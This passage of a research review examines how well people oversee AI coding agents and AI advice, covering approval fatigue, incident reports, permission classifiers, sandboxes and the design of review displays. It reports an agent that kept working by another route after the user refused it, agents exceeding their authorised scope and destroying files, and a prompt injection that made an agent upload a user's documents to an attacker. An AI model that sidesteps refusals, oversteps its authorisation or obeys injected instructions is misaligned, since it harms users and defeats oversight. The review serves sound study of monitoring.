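A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof of what a user wants, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. The volunteers described their own habits and may have been reluctant to admit carelessness, so the true share who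 skim or approve by default could be higher.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals. Trying another approach may be what the user wants if she objected only to one command. But if she objected to everything the agent was trying to do, she has to notice the workaround and stop it again.

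### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, someone suffered confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive or lost documents. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an AI agent label all of them and reviewed its work.

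User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the problem was automatic approval, often because the user had switched on what programmers call "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. These two groups add up to 111, so six reports must involve both problems.

The 290 reports can't show how often review fails, because hardly anyone posts about a prompt that prevented a deletion, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. They do show that inattentive reading is only part of the problem. With automatic approval, there is no prompt to read, and an uninformative prompt can mislead someone who reads every word.

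User review was also the least common of the three kinds of cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software that carries out its commands and is supposed to restrain it contributed to 218. If a company responded to such accidents only by telling users to read more carefully, most of the causes would remain.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to give up approving each step, but they don't all give up supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically 45 seconds.)

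Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. Salerno and colleagues found similar habits. Of their respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

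More interruptions don't necessarily mean better protection. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons users interrupted it, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the listed reasons are obviously connected with preventing harm. The users with 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users at the start.

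Anthropic itself considers this kind of supervision fallible, because the user has to pay enough attention to notice a problem. It expects problems to become harder to notice as agents write more complicated commands, and doubts the approach will work well when one person supervises several agents at once.

### Sandboxes and standing permissions

One way to reduce prompts is to limit the damage an agent can do. Claude Code does this with a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. The agent can change files inside a chosen folder, but the sandbox blocks changes elsewhere and connections to unapproved servers. The agent then needs permission only to cross that boundary. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%.

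The user still has to set the boundary in the right place. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests, and the software then asked to run the command again outside the sandbox. This brought the prompts back and pushed people to turn the protection off. Within the boundary, an agent could still delete the project it was working on. Approved connections can also be dangerous. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers.

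Users can also grant permission for a whole session, or for every future command of one type. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval prompts. Many of these rules were broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. With these permissions, users answer fewer prompts but approve actions they haven't seen.

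People don't necessarily want to decide in advance. Another group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually, perhaps because setting the rules made them feel protected. But Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the difference may have other causes.

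### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's most ambitious response is auto mode, in which an AI model called a classifier judges whether actions are safe and approves or blocks them in the user's place. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without this check. For most other actions, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is no, it reasons about the action more slowly before making a final decision.

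The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, the classifier blocked about 40 of them (0.4%). The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5%. The classifier also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With such a small sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. For example, a request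 to "clean up" a proposed change to the code doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

An independent test found much higher error rates when requests were vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as deleting old files, often without stating whose files they could delete. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions. Codex's checker approved 93% of its own agent's out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code's checker approved 80% of its agent's.

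The miss rate seems to depend heavily on how clear it is what the user has authorised:

| What Claude Code's classifier had to catch | Number of actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic's experiment with testers) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Out-of-scope actions, limits not stated (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% |
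| The same out-of-scope actions, limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 8% |

Anthropic updated the classifier between some of these tests, so the differences don't all come from the actions. But the last two rows cover the same actions. Yang and colleagues added the limits to each request, for instance that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. Blocks of permitted actions also fell, to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

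Writing one sentence at the start of a task is much less work than answering dozens of prompts. But the researchers derived their statements from the answer key, so they already knew which limits mattered. A user has to think of the limits before she knows what the agent will try to do.

### When auto mode beats manual approval

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described the feature as a substantial improvement for people who were skipping permission checks altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The company said auto mode suited tasks where the extra safety of manual approval wasn't worth the effort, and was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

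By August 2026, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with typical users instead of careful ones, and reported that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so having them also review every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts, but the experiment didn't test that.

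Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose the modes themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 such attacks on its latest models failed. Willison doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like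 a normal part of the job.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice depends on people reviewing as carefully as the reviewer in Anthropic's first comparison, but most of Anthropic's testers did not review carefully.

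The change moves some of the cost of checking to Anthropic, because the classifier uses extra computing power for each action it checks and the company stopped charging Claude Code users on these plans for it. Auto mode may also create more review later. Anthropic says that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode caused the increase, it gave their colleagues more pull requests to review.

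## How does what reviewers are shown change their accuracy and speed?

A reviewer has to work from what the tool shows her, which may be everything the AI did, a summary of it, the AI's reasons, its sources, its assumptions, or another AI's criticism. Each of these could help her find a mistake, but could also make a wrong answer look trustworthy.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent how much her family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits. The agent searches the web and gives her a figure, which she wants to check before buying.

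| What the tool shows | How it could make checking cheaper | How it could encourage acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace of every page and step | All the agent's evidence is there to inspect | It looks thorough, and few people will read it all |
| Summary ("compared day tickets with passes") | It takes seconds to read | A sensible plan can hide a badly executed step |
| Explanation of why the passes are cheaper | She can test each step of the argument | Fluent reasons can sound right when they are wrong |
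| Cited source, with the price quoted | She can compare the figure with the page | A link may reassure her even if she never opens it |
| Stated assumptions ("the family lives outside the state") | She learns which choices to question | She may think the list is complete |
| AI-written critique | It can point straight to a fault | If it raises no objection, she may stop looking |

An aid may improve review when it makes a claim easier to verify, but not when it only makes the claim sound reasonable. This hypothesis would fit the finding that people skip checks that take more effort than they are worth. An easier check is more often worth doing, whereas a persuasive explanation makes a fault seem less likely without changing how likely it is.

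### Full traces

The aquarium question comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Its trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

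In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and answer the aquarium question. Participants could edit the plan or take over the browser. Even so, 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong.

The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three added items when the cart had received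 only two, and the participant believed the trace.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Some had doubts but did not follow them up. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the errors participants would have caught with a better display. Participants were also handling three tasks at once, which would make any trace harder to follow.

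Long traces often contain the evidence a reviewer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The original mistake typically came about 18% of the way through, so a reviewer who reads only the last few steps would probably miss it.

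Claude, not a person, read and labelled these traces. Wang and colleagues left out seven traces longer than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass. At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, a person would need more than two hours to read 200,000 characters.

### Shorter versions of the trace

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A citation display gave a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification summary listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

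Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers with each display. They could still open the original trace.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

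The flowchart's weakness fits the hypothesis. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart can show that the agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order, but not that it misread one of them.

Participants were most accurate with the specification summary, but also slowest. They went back to the original trace eight times with it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some found it confusing to see requirements without the steps that led to them. The summary may have improved accuracy partly by making people investigate more, which adds to the work of checking.

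These results are only a rough guide. Each display came with its own three tasks, so the specification summary may have had easier ones. The difference between 39% and 65% is six judgments out of 23. The times also include thinking aloud and typing an explanation.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they liked the original trace least, but when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each supported checking, the original trace came first because of its detail.

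### A checklist linked to the evidence

The third study compared one new interface with the original trace. The new interface kept the trace but added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to highlighted passages and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant that something contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

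Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with original trace) / standard deviation

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the original trace. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, and J, a correction that shrinks estimates from small samples, was about 0.97. The standardized difference is therefore g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

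| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

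The study had only 12 participants, and its confidence intervals are wide. The results are consistent with the interface greatly reducing the time to find errors or slightly increasing it, and with it making judgments considerably more accurate or somewhat less accurate. Only the interval for the increase in participants' confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. The comparison of error-finding times also uses only 26 judgments, and the errors participants found with one display may have been easier than those they found with the other.

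The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46%) with each display. Overall accuracy rose slightly only because false alarms fell from two to none.

The new interface also made participants' confidence less useful for spotting errors. With the original trace, they were more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.0 out of 7 on average) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.6). With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 for right answers and 4.8 for wrong ones. An employer who sends low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would catch some errors with the original trace, but probably not with the new interface.

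The ticks may have contributed, because the researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. Participants could quickly find the passage behind a tick, but the tick itself was not independent evidence that the agent was right. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. An automated version would have to produce the ticks and highlights itself, and could add its own mistakes.

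### Written explanations

Earlier experiments had cast doubt on explanations that persuade people without helping them check. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a Harvard Business School experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

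Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject a proposal. They followed its recommendations more often when these came with written reasons, but their decisions were no better.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version of the research, in which AI recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with reasons. The reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI outperformed people working alone. Adding reasons brought no benefit in either version, but the two differ on whether it cancelled the benefit of the AI. Both results also depend on how well experts can judge an early-stage idea.

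Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't seem to help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in a large experiment that AI explanations, however persuasive, didn't meaningfully change people's accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

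However, explanations can help on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first tested 27 people on visual puzzles with a missing panel. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but did not rise further after the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence increased only after the explanation.

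Cohen and colleagues then tested 80 people on logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of them.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Wrong AI answers that participants corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's answer and its probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| AI's answer and an AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

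The hypothesis plausibly explains the difference between the two tasks. A reader can compare each step of an explanation with the words of a logic question, but with a visual puzzle she has to translate the explanation back into shapes before she can test it.

Cohen and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, and different AI models wrote the explanations for the two tasks, so the newer model may simply have explained things better. The expert explanations also weaken the hypothesis, because readers could compare them with the question just as easily, yet those explanations helped much less. Participants did rate the AI's explanations as clearer, and a clearer argument may be easier to check. Each group had only 20 people, and even with the best display, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

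Seeing an AI's answer can also mislead reviewers before they read any reasons for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. Displaying its answer almost stopped people from saying they didn't know. People with access to AI were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. Real AI advice is often right, so these figures exaggerate the harm in ordinary use, but they are a reason to test tools that withhold the AI's conclusion.

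### Quoted evidence and AI critiques

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

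The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better, so those were the sentences worth escalating to a person.

Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and a tenth group no help. Only showing search results and quoted passages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the escalated sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, versus 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help.

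Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right (86%) but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis because the same fact-checker that helped raters by giving them something to verify misled them when its output also included a conclusion.

AI-written criticism was less effective. One group of raters saw two complete cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The two cases did not mislead raters when the AI was wrong, but they did not help when the AI was right. This group was significantly less accurate than raters who saw only the evidence, and may have ignored both cases. Reading two opposing arguments also gives a reviewer more to check.

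Jain and colleagues also discuss CriticGPT, an earlier model that looks for faults in another AI's work. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Finding more real faults also tends to mean inventing more false ones. Each invented fault takes up a reviewer's time, so a critic that misses fewer faults may still give reviewers more work.

In a later round, quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. These raters came from the same pool but had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%. Perhaps they could now find good evidence themselves. If so, showing it to them might still have saved them time, but the comparison was about accuracy.

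In the study's most encouraging result, Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of raters aided by quoted evidence and reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% using unaided raters. But the unaided raters worked earlier, so some of this improvement may also have come from practice.

### Knowing what to check

A quick check doesn't help if it tests the wrong thing. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the hidden faults, and one task shows where their checks went wrong. The agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

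| How far participants got | Cases (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted check. In 23 cases, they did only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. Many treated the passed tests as proof that the code was correct, despite the researchers' warning. An "all tests passed" message can be true and quick to read but encourage people to accept faulty code.

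Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra time includes making the repair, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Participants did some extra checking in about 91% of cases in both halves of the experiment, but the share in which they recognised the fault rose from 31% to 54%, apparently because their checks were better aimed.

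Participants easily found the problem when a test failed and a comment named it. The comment worked like a critique that was always right, but all real AI critics make mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could list the requirements that the tests don't cover. They did not test this idea, but it would address the step at which most participants failed.

The hypothesis is therefore more convincing about persuasion than about verification. No experiment here shows that a more persuasive explanation helps people catch errors, and several suggest that it makes them more likely to accept wrong answers. Making verification easier can save time, as the Microsoft interface probably did. But it seems to reduce missed errors only when it points the reviewer to the error and gives her evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's own account. DeepMind's quotations came word for word from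 web pages, while Microsoft's ticks were based on the agent's own account of what it had done. That difference could explain why only the quotations improved accuracy, though the tasks and the people also differed.

### Risk scores in child welfare

In most of these experiments, participants knew little about the case beyond what was on the screen. Child welfare caseworkers often know much more. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, where an algorithm scores the risk to a child.

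The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When a score conflicted with their view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and certain risk factors, or lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score, although they did not object to such tools in principle.

The hypothesis is about how an aid changes a reviewer's judgment, but these caseworkers often gave the aid little weight. A score takes a second to read and gives a caseworker nothing to verify, so she can dismiss it as quickly as accept it. Dismissing it may be sensible if she knows something about the family that the algorithm doesn't, but she could also miss a correct warning. Eiermann and colleagues studied how caseworkers used the scores, not whether their decisions were right.

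## How do the number, order and pace of reviews change accuracy and speed?

A reviewer may judge the same output differently depending on how many she has already seen, how many of them were faulty, whether she formed her own view first, and how quickly she has to decide. Most research on the first two factors comes from outside AI review, such as studies of hospital alerts and airport security. Researchers have directly tested the effect of forming a view first on people working with AI, but they know much less about the effect of pace.

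### Repeated alerts

Medical-record software shows clinicians alerts, such as reminders that a vaccine is due or warnings that two drugs interact. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of these alerts, depending on the study, and people usually blame "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for this fatigue. Clinicians might receive more alerts than they can sort through, or they might get used to an alert over time.

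The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013, including more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care. The table compares clinicians above and below the median on three measures.

| Measure | Reminders accepted, clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted, clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
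| Share of reminders repeated for the same patient within a year | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients seen per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |

After adjustment for other differences, each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that a clinician would accept any given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when she gets three per visit would accept about 14% at four and 10% at five. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of acceptance. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients, and acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over the following months. Overload therefore fits these results better than habituation does.

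These are comparisons between clinicians, not an experiment. A rejected reminder also isn't necessarily a mistake, since a doctor who declined a test for good reason in March may decline it again in June. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10.

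The timing of alerts matters too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. One participant reported no fatigue from the alerts because they were too poor to rely on. A hospital that surveyed its staff only about fatigue could mistake such an answer for a sign that the alerts worked well.

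Clinical alerts are an imperfect model for the review of AI, because the software is checking the clinician. Another difference is that inattentive clinicians dismiss alerts to get on with the job, while inattentive users of AI agents approve requests for the same reason. But Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more approval prompts, which suggests that a large number of requests can weaken attention in both cases.

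### When faults are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a suitcase X-ray. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

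Searchers could miss more targets because they see less well or because they demand more evidence before they say "there's one". Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of caution, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets found, and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. Someone who misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of images without a target has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If she becomes more cautious about reporting targets, she might miss 50% of them and raise false alarms on only 2.3% of images without one. Her d′ is still about 2 because she can tell targets from other objects as well as before, but her c has risen to about 1 because she says "nothing there" far more often.

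The second explanation fits the evidence much better. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets made people much more cautious (a standardized difference of 1.80) but did not reliably change their sensitivity (0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). The effect was not reliably smaller in professionals, such as radiologists, than in novices. The most extreme results came from the smaller studies, so 1.80 is probably too high, but the direction of the effect was very consistent.

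The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. If targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people not to expect targets. By contrast, participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more hidden faults after seeing their earlier results. Two-thirds of their tasks began with faulty code, so the results would have taught them to expect faults.

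It is hard to make people find rare targets without also increasing false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in a field experiment, in which 290 people competed for prizes by labelling images of white blood cells. Of these images, 20% were cancerous, and some came with feedback. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

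Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help if they all tend to miss the same kind of thing. If each person independently catches a fault with probability *p* and a majority of three decides, the group catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Three reviewers who each catch 40% of faults would catch only 35% by majority vote. If one objection were enough, they would catch 78%, but if each also flagged 10% of sound items, together they would flag 27% of them.

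Epping and colleagues had more success by asking people for probabilities instead of a yes or no. They adjusted the answers using images with known labels, averaged nine people's answers for each image, then adjusted the average. The miss rate was about 9%, compared with 28% for ordinary votes, and the false alarm rate was about 3%. But this method takes nine people per image, and they were labeling cells, not checking an AI.

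### How often the AI is wrong

Radiologists who use computer-aided detection are closer to reviewers of AI. *The message matters* explains that when the software correctly marks a cancer, readers miss fewer cancers, but when it fails to mark one, they miss more than they would without the software. However, the rare target in these studies is a cancer, whereas a reviewer of AI is looking for a rare error by the AI.

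Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people apply for SNAP benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Thirty-one worked without the chatbot, and the rest saw its suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions into the test in advance and controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21.

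| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot improved accuracy on average, because caseworkers on their own got only half of these questions right. But on the 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time, and a wrong suggestion reduced this by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds, as caseworkers accepted errors that most of them would not have made themselves.

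They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions correct with a chatbot that was always right. Raising the chatbot's accuracy above about 80% therefore improved their scores less and less, a pattern Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

How often caseworkers agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly with its quality. If the low-prevalence effect carried over to this task, those with a nearly perfect chatbot should have accepted its suggestions more readily than those with a poor one. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (r = 0.04).

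That doesn't rule out the effect in AI review. Nobody told the caseworkers which answers were right, and the effect in visual search is weaker without feedback. Some groups were also very small, with only seven people seeing the chatbot that was right 73% of the time. But the experiment suggests that reviewers can't tell how often an AI fails by working with it for half an hour.

### Forming a judgement first

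A tool can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a term that also covers compulsory pauses and questions. It should counter automation bias, because the reviewer can compare the AI's answer with her own. Older research on computer-aided detection supports this. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, clinicians over-rely on the software's marks more when they see them at the start than when they see them after making a first decision.

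Recent trials with AI are less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it.

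The AI was wrong in all of the last ten recordings, so participants could answer correctly only by rejecting its advice. Participants who saw the AI's answer before judging accepted 35% of its errors, compared with 48% for those who judged for themselves first. The second group's initial answers had not become significantly worse over the session, so they often gave up a right answer. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

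A real system probably wouldn't collapse this quickly. In the last ten recordings, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording, which may have confused people independently of the AI. The trial is strong evidence that making a first judgement doesn't ensure people stand by it, but it doesn't prove that judging first is harmful.

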